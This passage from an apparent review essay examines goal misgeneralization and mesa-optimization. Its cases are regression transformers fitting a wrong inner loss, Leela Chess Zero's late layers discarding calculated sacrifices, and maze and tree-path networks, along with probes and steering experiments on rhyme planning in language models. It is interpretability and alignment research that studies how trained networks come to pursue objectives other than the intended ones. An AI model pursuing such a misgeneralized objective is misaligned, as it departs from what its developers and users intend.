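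The shape of the error curve is better evidence of a wrong inner loss than its height. With 20 unknowns and about 20 examples, least squares can fit every noisy label exactly, but this often requires extreme weights, so its error peaks near 20 examples and falls again as more arrive. The network's error had this peak too, although it followed least squares less closely around that point. A network that was merely confused by the noise would not be expected to do especially badly at 20 examples. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* points out that a network trained without noise could not be expected to have learned the right penalty. Still, this is the clearest case of a wrong inner loss among the regression experiments, because the network reproduces the characteristic mistake of least squares, the loss that suited its training.

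Unlike mispairing, an unsuitable penalty matters less as the prompt gets longer. With ten copies of the noiseless point (1, 1), the penalized estimate is 10/11, or about 0.91, and with a hundred it is 0.99. In *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, Demir and Doğan (2025) derived the same pattern for an attention layer with weights chosen to imitate the best penalized fit to its training data. Changes in the noise or in the typical size of the slopes did the most harm when there were few examples.

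The best penalty depends on more than the noise. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the corresponding term also depends on the length of the training prompts, and it reduces to the label noise only with unlimited data. A network's penalty could therefore be unsuitable just because people give it longer or shorter prompts than it trained on.

A change in the family of tasks can do more lasting damage. Suppose each input has two numbers, but the second never affects the label in training. A network could learn to ignore the second number, which amounts to an infinite penalty on its slope. If that number then starts to matter, no number of examples will make the network use it. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) studies tasks with this kind of restricted structure and traces errors on new tasks to a term that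 grows as the structure of those tasks departs from that of the training tasks.

### When the optimization breaks down

In many failures under distribution shift, the old inner loss would still give the right answer, but the network does not reach its minimum. In one test in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, the network received 40 noiseless examples, enough for least squares to make no error at all. The network's error was 0.0006 on familiar inputs, but it rose to 0.58 when the inputs were three times larger and to 0.30 when they were three times smaller. Tripling the weights instead raised it only to 0.028. In another test, the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, and the network matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving.

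*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* describes a much sharper breakdown. In its simplest task, the network had to continue a straight line whose two coefficients lay between −1 and 1 during training. Its mean squared error was 0.000009 on such lines, 0.04 when the range of the coefficients was doubled, and 27 when the range was ten times as wide. Always predicting zero would give an error of about 44 at that widest range. The line that minimized the squared error was still the correct one, since doubling every label doubles the fitted line.

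The paper traces the breakdown partly to the network's last normalization step, which limits how large its output can be. Beyond a certain point, the predictions level off at fixed values, whatever the examples are. But a network trained without this step still failed, as did one that received labels rescaled by their own size and had its answer scaled back afterwards. The paper also found that attention can concentrate on a small part of the prompt when the data change, so the prediction depends on only a few examples. It argues that a network running a standard regression algorithm would not fail so abruptly. If that is right, these networks may never have had a general inner loss that could be the wrong one.

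Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's result in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) is harder to classify. They proved that a single linear attention layer can learn to do regression and can cope with several kinds of change, but not with a change in the input distribution, even when that distribution varied across training prompts. In their experiments, large transformers with nonlinear layers did better, especially after training on varied input distributions.

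A one-dimensional example shows the difficulty. If the inputs have a variance of 1 and the labels are *y* = 2*x*, the average of *xy* over the examples is 2. This is the right slope, so a layer that only averages these products will predict well. If the variance rises to 4, the average becomes 8, although the slope is still 2. This is the problem of the fixed step size again, since a step that suited the old variance is four times too large for the new one.

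Demir and Doğan show that adjusting the attention temperature, a number that divides the scores in an attention layer, can repair this. In their simplified model, when the prompt is long, the best temperature is approximately the factor by which the variance of the inputs has grown. Here that factor is 4, and dividing by it brings the slope back from 8 to 2. When examples are few, noisier labels also raise the best temperature, because a higher temperature shrinks the estimate, much as a stronger penalty would. The same adjustment can therefore correct a step that is too large or a penalty that is too weak, so we cannot tell from its success which was the problem.

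They also tried this on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using science questions. They replaced some of the answers in the examples with wrong but related ones. Adjusting the temperature improved the model's own answers, and the best temperature rose with the share of wrong examples, as their theory predicts. But nobody has identified an inner loss in Llama 2, so the result doesn't show whether its inner loss was wrong.

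### A wrong loss or a mistaken assumption

The layer that averages products raises a more general problem. It fails to minimize the squared error on the new data, so its optimization seems to have broken down. But it perfectly minimizes a different loss:

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - w \cdot \text{average}(xy)$$

This loss is lowest when *w* equals the average, which is now 8. It also equals half the mean squared error, apart from a constant, if we assume the inputs have a variance of 1. The layer's slope of 8 therefore fits three descriptions: the layer failed to minimize the right loss, it minimized the wrong one, or it relied on a mistaken assumption about the inputs.

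The clearer cases can also be described in two ways. A penalty of 1 amounts to assuming a certain amount of noise, and pairing all neighbors amounts to assuming that each item depends on the one before it. In Bayesian terms, the network still finds the most probable rule after a shift, but under assumptions about the data that are no longer correct. On this view, the network's goal is accurate prediction, which is the right goal.

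Some researchers prefer to describe a trained transformer as a Bayesian learner. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) takes this approach and proves that such a network can adapt to tasks of varying difficulty and tolerate some differences between training and test data.

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for such expectations in models from the Qwen family. They gave the models points from random curves and tested which kind of curve best explained the models' predictions. The predictions fitted rough, jagged curves better than smooth ones, even when the true curves were smooth. Part of this result came from the method, since the predictions of an ideal learner that expected smooth curves also seemed to fit rough ones better. After a correction, the models seemed to expect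 smoother curves in some cases, though they still favored curves that change over short distances. Further training on smooth curves shifted the models' expectations toward smooth curves. This could also be described as replacing one inner loss with another, and the experiment doesn't favor either description.

The two descriptions might predict different responses to evidence. Someone with a mistaken assumption should correct it after seeing enough examples, while someone with the wrong goal would only use the examples to pursue that goal better. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, work out when examples can correct a misleading prompt. In Indian English, for instance, "revert" can mean "reply", but a language model may have learned from computer code that it means "undo". They show that, under some conditions, enough examples can outweigh a single unfamiliar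 instruction like this. But if training gave a task no probability, the model cannot select it directly, however many examples it receives.

By this test, the unsuitable penalty looks like an assumption because its effect fades as examples arrive, but the mispairing doesn't look like one. With labels that are exactly *y* = 2*x*, anyone who considered the possibility of separate pairs would notice after a few examples that a slope of 2 fits every label perfectly, while a network that minimizes the mispaired loss stays at 0.4. The mispairing could still be an assumption rather than a wrong goal, since an assumption that leaves no room for alternatives would be just as permanent. The test therefore distinguishes faults that examples can correct from those they can't, which isn't quite the distinction between assumptions and goals.

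Von Oswald and colleagues favor the language of objectives. They describe the pairing layer as building a training set out of the prompt, and say that once it has done so, "the mesa-objective function is defined". If a programmer ran least squares on a spreadsheet in which one column had slipped down a row, we would blame the data and not the loss function, because the programmer has a separate idea of which rows belong together and could use it to find the mistake. There is no evidence that these networks contain such a standard. As far as anyone has shown, the only criterion that guides their later layers is the squared error on neighboring pairs.

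The experiment also fits Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. The trained separator suggests that the networks needed only a little tuning to do the intended task much better. Their behavior seems to fit a different task, finding one rule that predicts every item from the one before it. The least-squares control's similar error curve supports this, though matching predictions would be better evidence than matching errors.

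Researchers could distinguish the two descriptions in a network that had learned to choose between ways of pairing items. They could train one on both dynamical systems and regression problems, so that it had to work out from each prompt which items belonged together. They could then start a prompt with a dynamical system and switch to regression halfway through. If the network changed its pairing after a few examples, it would make sense to say it had been mistaken about the data. If its activations showed that it had recognized the regression problem but its later layers still fitted every neighboring pair, "the wrong objective" would be the better description.

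## Whether look-ahead inside a chess network decides its move

Researchers could use only the regression networks' wrong answers to infer what the later layers were optimizing. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, provides more direct evidence because its neural network sometimes favors the winning move in its middle layers and then outputs a different one.

### A network trained to predict a search

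Leela normally chooses its moves by a tree search, which explores possible continuations with the help of a neural network. The network has a policy head, which gives every legal move a probability, and a value head, which predicts a win, draw or loss. Without the tree search, the network can play the move with the highest probability after a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network has a Lichess rating above 2600 when it plays this way.

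*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the policy head learns. For each position in the training games, the tree search counts how often it visited each legal move. A move receives more visits if the network gave it a high probability beforehand or if the positions it leads to look good. The policy head learns to predict each move's share of the visits, so if 600 of 800 visits went to a knight move, the target for that move is 75%. Its base objective is therefore to predict the result of a search without running one.

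Leela's network is a useful borderline case of a network that does not act. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned from searches guided by an earlier network, so its own outputs did not affect its training data. But the data came from self-play, and the finished network is normally used inside an engine that acts. The task also creates unusually strong training pressure toward internal search, because Leela's policy head has to predict the result of a search in every position, while a text predictor only sometimes has to do so.

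### Traces of future moves

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's network for look-ahead on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each side's turn counts as one. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move before it recommends the knight's.

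Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues made small changes to each position, such as removing a piece, that changed Leela's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations of a single square from the altered position into the original. In layer 10, copying the third move's destination square had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only about 37%.

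The information on h4 also has to reach g6, where it can affect the score of the knight's move. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it there. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of this head's 4,096 attention weights to zero did at least as much damage as a fall from 50% to 18% in the correct move's probability. Other heads follow how particular pieces move, for example by connecting a square to those a rook could reach from it. Jenner and colleagues blocked information on the third move's square from reaching these heads, which should hide what the rook would do once it got there. This did at least as much damage in 60% of the puzzles they tested. A probe could also predict the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a network with random weights.

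*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines. The square of the fifth move often affected the network's choice of first move. A probe could also recover some information about the seventh move, though with low accuracy. The same head in layer 12 seemed to carry information back from the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third. Its role depended on the pattern of captures and was larger when the line ended in checkmate. In some kinds of puzzle, no single head made much difference.

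These results do not show how the network looks ahead. A commenter on Jenner's forum post about the project suspected that the network had learned to recognize patterns several moves long. It might have learned, for instance, that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. The network could then take later moves into account without working through the positions that follow. Cruz admits that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The network may use a somewhat general method, since one head does the same job for the third, fifth and seventh moves, but that head's dependence on the type of puzzle suggests a collection of specialized methods.

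### Candidates, evaluation and selection

Looking ahead along one line is not enough for search, which also requires the network to evaluate several candidates and choose based on those evaluations. As Jenner points out in the post, a network could examine a single promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a safe-looking move without examining any others.

Cruz looked for signs that the network compares candidate moves in 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to which the network gave about equal probability. Patching the destination of one first move made the other more likely. This is weak evidence of comparison because the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, so lowering one raises the total for the rest. Patching the third move of one line often had the same effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the scores of both first moves depend partly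 on what would follow them.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found further signs that a newer Leela network processes candidate moves in parallel. They broke its computation into features, many with a recognizable chess meaning, and picked out the 100 that most affected each of the two most likely moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly favored one move. The network's design encourages this separation because each move's score is computed from the final activations at the move's starting and ending squares. A network of simple heuristics with the same design might therefore also process its candidates separately.

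There is also some evidence of evaluation. In one position, a queen could give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. Lin and colleagues took a feature that marks squares an enemy rook defends and copied it onto h7. The probability of the capture fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as expected if the network takes into account whether the rook could recapture.

The policy head in Leela's network scores every legal move and favors the highest. This selection isn't enough to make the network an optimizer, because an image classifier does the same with its labels, and every classifier would then count as one. Leela's network is a better candidate than a classifier because a move's score depends partly on where the move leads.

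The 2019 definition from Hubinger and colleagues also requires an explicitly represented objective. In the post, Jenner suggests that Leela could search without representing the goal of winning anywhere, and thinks it quite unlikely that the network contains a search that someone could redirect to a different goal. None of these experiments shows that the policy head ranks moves by the value head's prediction of the result, which would be an obvious criterion.

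### Solutions that the output drops

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether the move that look-ahead supports is also the move the network outputs. To find the move preferred at each layer, they removed the contributions of all later layers and passed what remained to the policy head. Moves chosen this way gave a chess rating of around 1,000 at the middle layers and 1,670 at the second-to-last layer, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

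Although the later layers play much better overall, they sometimes discard a correct solution. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", which an intermediate layer solved but the full network did not. They used the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues to exclude puzzles that simple heuristics could solve. These criteria also left 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison. Almost half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

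With so many layers to read, some will produce the right move by luck. The middle layers also tend to favor captures and checks, and about three quarters of the solutions start with a check, so a crude preference for checks could often lead to the right move. To reduce this problem, Sandmann and colleagues included a puzzle only if the full network gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the solution once the earlier moves had been played. The network could therefore follow the winning line once the first move had been made.

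The look-ahead tests showed the same patterns on these puzzles as on the solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, cutting the single attention weight that carries information back from the third move reduced the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So look-ahead was still raising the probability of a move that the network went on to reject.

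Look-ahead was not always the main reason the network favored a move. Sandmann and colleagues selected forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the correct move was still the favorite in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the same attention weight removed the correct move from first place in 30% of these puzzles. In the others, different heads may have done the same job, or simpler preferences may have been enough to keep the move first.

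In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. But the researchers got this figure by making each move and running the network again on the resulting position, and the policy head never has that comparison when it selects a move. The result shows that the network can identify the better position once it is on the board, but not that it had done so while choosing the move.

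Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network preferred a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves affected king safety, threats and other quantities that Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, uses to evaluate positions. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and gave less weight to attack.

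To test whether this caution caused the errors, they steered the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations. The most effective direction, added at the second-to-last layer, made the network give less weight to limiting the opponent's threats. They chose its strength on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, where the network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside that set.

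Removing an override cannot explain all of this improvement, because the steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so steering towards aggressive play could find some of them even where the network had no solution to recover. Sandmann and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by steering the network in a similar way as early as layer 2. The middle layers processed the recovered solutions much as before, and about three quarters of the gain appeared only in the final layer. This suggests that steering mostly works by reducing how strongly the final layer overrides the solution. They still do not know what mechanism in the network produces its cautious play.

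Lin and colleagues describe a similar mistake in the newer network. In their position with the queen, the network gave checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Removing one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Suppressing a feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. They conclude that the network gave too much weight to defense, though they base this on a detailed study of only one position.

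### Whether the caution is part of the objective

Leela's look-ahead did not decide the move in any of the forgotten puzzles, so finding look-ahead in a network is not enough to show that it decides the move. Critics who require one objective for the whole network had argued that a network can contain an optimizer without being one, and Leela shows how this can happen. Its look-ahead affects the output, but it is one of several influences, so even the exact criterion it uses might not be the network's objective.

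One could reply that the mesa-optimizer is the whole network, so its objective could be whatever the look-ahead and the cautious layers favor together. Sacrifices usually lose, and the network's calculations may be unreliable, so discounting a calculated sacrifice makes sense. The final layer's higher chess rating supports this view.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the original training search on the puzzles to find out what the base objective would have asked for.

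| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the search's visits that went to the solution | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability of the solution, last layer but one | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Median probability of the solution, final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles where the last layer but one was closer to the training target | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The figures for forgotten puzzles are more informative than those for solved puzzles, which include only puzzles the final layer gets right and so make it look better than it is. If the forgotten positions had appeared in training, almost all of the target probability would have been on the solution. The network therefore fails at its own base objective in these positions, and the final layer usually makes the failure worse. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference that is sensible in ordinary positions but carries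 over to rare ones where it is wrong.

If the caution is part of what the network optimizes, the network seems to have a wrong mesa-objective. This comes close to Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, because a small adjustment restores the intended behavior in most cases and the mistakes are consistent with a different task, something like avoiding risk. Defining the objective as whatever the network ends up choosing would be empty, but the claim that it plays too safely led to the correct prediction that the steering would work on thousands of puzzles the researchers had not used to choose it.

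But the value head's ratings make it doubtful that safety is a goal of its own. If the network preferred safe positions to winning ones, the value head might be expected to rate the safe positions higher, but it almost always gives the higher rating to the position after the sacrifice. The caution is easier to explain as a mistaken rule of thumb about which moves win. This argument is not conclusive, because the two heads were trained on different targets and need not agree.

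An external search can correct the mistake. The complete engine played the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of eight positions, and in 99.1% with a budget of 2,048. A network used on its own would have no such correction. One possible example is a transformer that learned chess from Stockfish's evaluations and plays without an external search. It is a cleaner case of a network that only maps inputs to outputs, but Jenner and colleagues could only suggest that it might look ahead too.

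### Finding a path through a tree

Researchers have learned more about how supervised networks solve simpler problems. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer to find paths through trees with 16 nodes. The input listed the connections in random order and named a starting node (the root) and a goal. The network had to output the path between them, and did so correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

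The network works backwards from the goal. Suppose A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and D leads to the goal, G. The first layer copies G to the position where the network will make its prediction. The second layer looks up which node leads to G and adds D, and the third looks up which node leads to D and adds B. B is directly below A, so it is the right first step. To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each layer's output with its output for a different tree that had the same node at that distance above the goal. For paths of up to five steps, this hardly affected performance.

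The network computes several steps ahead, but it doesn't compare candidates. Every node below the root has exactly one parent, so tracing the path from the goal up to the root involves no choices. By the 2019 definition this is not a search, even though the network has something that looks very much like a goal. It would do better on the separability test than the regression networks, because the user can specify a different goal and the same layers will trace the path back from it.

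When the goal is more than five steps away, the network does not have enough layers to climb the whole path. It partly makes up for this by working out other pieces of the path in parallel and joining them. As a fallback, its last two layers raise the probability of any child of the current node that has children of its own. This is sensible because a node without children is a dead end unless it is the goal. But the rule ignores where the goal is, so it cannot choose between two branches that both continue. Although the network works towards the goal in easy cases, it therefore relies partly on a rule that does not depend on the goal when the cases are hard.

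### Mazes with loops

Recurrent networks avoid the depth limit because they can apply the same layers any number of times. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), networks trained on small mazes solved more than 70% of larger ones with five extra rounds of computation. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), a network trained on 9 by 9 mazes with 30 rounds solved a far larger one with 10,000. The researchers also replaced the network's activations halfway through a maze with those from a different maze, and it still solved the original almost every time. This self-correction is closer to what Demski calls control than to choosing from a list of candidates.

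Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested this network on new kinds of maze in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024). Given enough rounds, it solved every maze they tried up to 99 by 99, as long as the maze otherwise resembled the training mazes. But its accuracy dropped sharply when the mazes contained loops, and extra rounds did not help.

The network's mistakes suggest how it works. One way to solve a maze is to fill in every dead end, then fill in the new dead ends this creates, until only the route from start to finish remains. If the route contains a loop, this method leaves the whole loop because it has no dead end to fill. The network's answers contained the same loops. Across 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, its output matched that of dead-end filling 98.8% of the time, including when both were wrong.

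This is stronger evidence of a competent but wrong procedure than the similar error curves in the regression experiments, because it comes from comparing the answers themselves. Earlier work had suggested that the network fills dead ends, so Knutson and colleagues did not invent the explanation to fit the new failures. They suggest that goal misgeneralization may be the cause. In the training mazes, removing every dead end always left the correct path, so aiming to remove dead ends and aiming to find the shortest path gave the same answers. In mazes with loops, the network still reliably removes the dead ends but no longer finds the shortest path.

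However, dead-end filling does not compare possible routes. If it has an objective, that objective is a state in which no dead ends remain, and an observer could just as well describe the network as following a rule. Like the lunar lander that steers towards red ground, the network can competently do the wrong thing without searching.

The network doesn't follow the rule perfectly either. In training, it always started at a dead end. When the starting point could be anywhere, accuracy on mazes of the original size fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would still have solved them. Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in these mistakes, which look more like a failure of capability.

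*Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) describes a later maze solver with a milder limit. It learned routes of up to 100 steps in 39-by-39 mazes. It could follow longer routes almost perfectly at that size if the researchers restarted it from the end of each predicted stretch, but it did worse on 99-by-99 mazes. Sandmann and colleagues also cite evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Those networks learned to act by reinforcement learning, so they are less useful for deciding whether a network that only maps inputs to outputs can have an objective.

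Knutson and colleagues tried to fix the problem with loops by including some in the training mazes. Even a small number greatly improved overall accuracy, but the retrained networks scaled less well to larger mazes, and their answers no longer matched any method the researchers could identify. That makes it harder to predict how they would fail on another new kind of maze, even though they make fewer mistakes on mazes with loops.

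## Whether planning ahead in language models amounts to pursuing an objective

A maze or a chess position comes with a goal that somebody chose in advance. Most text doesn't, but a rhyming couplet does in a sense, because its second line has to rhyme with its first. A language model could write most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and choose a rhyming word only at the end. Or it could choose that word first and write a line that leads up to it, which would look more like pursuing a goal.

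In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested for planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by the company. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then broke its computation into features, which are patterns of activity that each tend to represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

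These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead and dropped the word "like", because the "rabbit" features had been promoting a comparison. The researchers also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green". In the carrot poem, steering at any token other than the newline had no effect on the final word.

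This is good evidence that the model can plan a line, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not have planned ahead in those poems.

### Information a model holds and information it uses

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same behavior in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word from a model's activations. In every Gemma-3 model and the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the probes did clearly better at the newline than at the first word of the second line. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

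They then used activation patching to test whether the models used this information. For example, they copied the newline's activations from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear" into an otherwise identical prompt whose first line ended in "fright", to see whether the second line would then rhyme with "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activations at every layer changed the rhyme this way 67% of the time. In each of the other 13 models, it did so at most 7% of the time, even in a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but a steering test with far more data gave the same result for the largest model in each family.

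So most of these models apparently did not use the rhyme information at the newline. They used the last word of the first line while writing the second. When Ma and Rui patched that word instead of the newline, the rhyme changed in about three quarters of the completions from the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division among 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" was also active at the newline after a first line with that rhyme. It was not active after the second line, when there was no rhyme left to plan. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar feature, but it was not active at the newline, and steering there did not work.

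Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and Maar and colleagues count this as evidence of planning. It is weaker evidence than the newline result because the last word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations is much like changing the prompt. A model that selected a rhyming word only when it had to produce one would respond the same way.

Even at the newline, most of the information these models carry forward may be about a sound rather than a specific word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer the line towards "night" or "light", they changed the chosen word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. They suggest that planning for a specific word may appear only in larger models.

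In two smaller models, the choice of rhyme seems to come much later. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, injected a feature for "around" at each position of an unfinished poem. The word's probability rose to 46% with the injection at the last token before the rhyming word, and stayed close to zero with it anywhere else. As in Claude, only one position matters, but a choice made just before the word is not planning ahead. According to a correction from July 2026, the newline has no causal effect in these models.

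### Whether the rhyme shapes the words before it

A model could store a rhyme early and still write the rest of the line without preparing for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause a particular word or concept to appear later, and it must also cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. The paper calls the first condition forward planning and the second backward planning.

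The tests used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" if the noun that follows is "accountant". The largest model usually chose "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the planned noun was affecting the choice of article.

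The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Even without this steering, the largest model rhymed only about 60% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, and had the steered model complete each. It was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. The steering had changed some of the earlier words, but apparently not in a way that prepared for the new rhyme.

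The internal evidence fits this. The larger models seem to write most of the second line with little planning, then retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they get near the end. There were a few signs of shorter-range planning. In some couplets, for example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, leaving something like "And stood for years, enduring every". If a planned rhyme for "brick" had influenced these words, the model should still complete the line with a word like "trick" more often than chance. All the models did so, including the Qwen3 models.

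The two tests may have given different results because Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could get the rhyme from it whatever the second line contained. Removing the first line makes the test more sensitive but allows another explanation. A line that follows one ending in "light" may well be about darkness, and "night" would fit it whether or not the model had planned the rhyme. Maar and colleagues' steered lines are better evidence, because the first line kept its subject while the target rhyme changed. These lines led the model to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led it to theirs. Meaning could still explain some of this, since steering towards words like "light" and "night" may also change what the line is about.

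The researchers found a clearer example of backward planning outside poetry. They told Gemma 3 27B that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and had it complete an answer beginning "Now there". It would normally continue with "are 3". With steering at the question mark, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and answered "1" 58% of the time. But when the researchers typed "is" without steering, it never answered "1". This suggests that the steering had changed a planned number and that the verb followed from it. The effect was much weaker on most other prompts.

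### What pretraining alone produces

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial assistant, and companies normally train such models with reinforcement learning after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model only learns to predict text. A model is clearly non-agentic only if it has had no training beyond pretraining.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may put little pressure on a model to plan. If the model fails to predict "an" before "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway, and the model can then predict the noun. Under reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan.

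But some of the behavior appears after pretraining alone. Maar and colleagues found that newline steering worked in the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B as well as in the instruction-tuned versions, which were further trained to follow requests. The instruction-tuned versions rhymed better and generally showed more signs of planning.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared the two versions of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. For the couplet about the carrot, the tuned version ended its line with "habit" but showed no sign of planning it. It did sometimes plan when writing code. In one problem, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as 1. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this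 feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the rule.

Nainani and colleagues applied this method to 60 problems that the tuned version could solve, and could classify 24 of them. The pretrained version solved all 11 problems where the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where it had planned. They also found planning in the pretrained version, so they conclude that tuning refines an existing ability to plan. The difference in scores is less informative, because the problems that involve planning may be harder.

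Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) provide the cleanest examples of non-agentic networks in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, where they trained small models from scratch only to predict tokens. In one task, the model received a list of a graph's connections and had to output a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The researchers measured how much information the activations before the first output contained about each later step. On short paths, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. In models trained on an artificial grammar, the information about later steps had fallen by about four fifths after ten tokens. How far ahead a predictor plans therefore seems to depend on what it has to predict. These measurements show only what information is present,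 since the researchers did not intervene on the activations.

| Study | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Commercial assistant, trained further after pretraining |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Instruction-tuned, with separate tests of pretrained versions |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, 0.6 to 70 billion | Unspecified |
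| Maar and colleagues | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3, 1 to 32 billion | Both versions of each model, except the largest Qwen3 |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Both versions |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Pretrained only |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | Small models trained for the study | Token prediction only |

Instruction tuning can involve imitating good answers, reinforcement learning or both, and none of these studies separates their effects. The models are also small by the standards of late 2026. If planning increases with size, as several of the studies suggest, larger pretrained models may plan further ahead than these do.

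### Comparing candidates or committing to one

Under the 2019 definition from Hubinger and colleagues, planning a rhyme would count as optimization only if the model compared possible rhymes by some criterion. Lindsey and colleagues describe Claude as considering several alternatives, since "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and suppressing one led the model to use the other. But the sound of "grab it" could have activated both words, and the model could then have used whichever was more active. Every next-token predictor has several possible words active in this sense when it assigns them probabilities. To show that the model was searching, researchers would need to find scores for the two words that depended on something like how good a line each would make.

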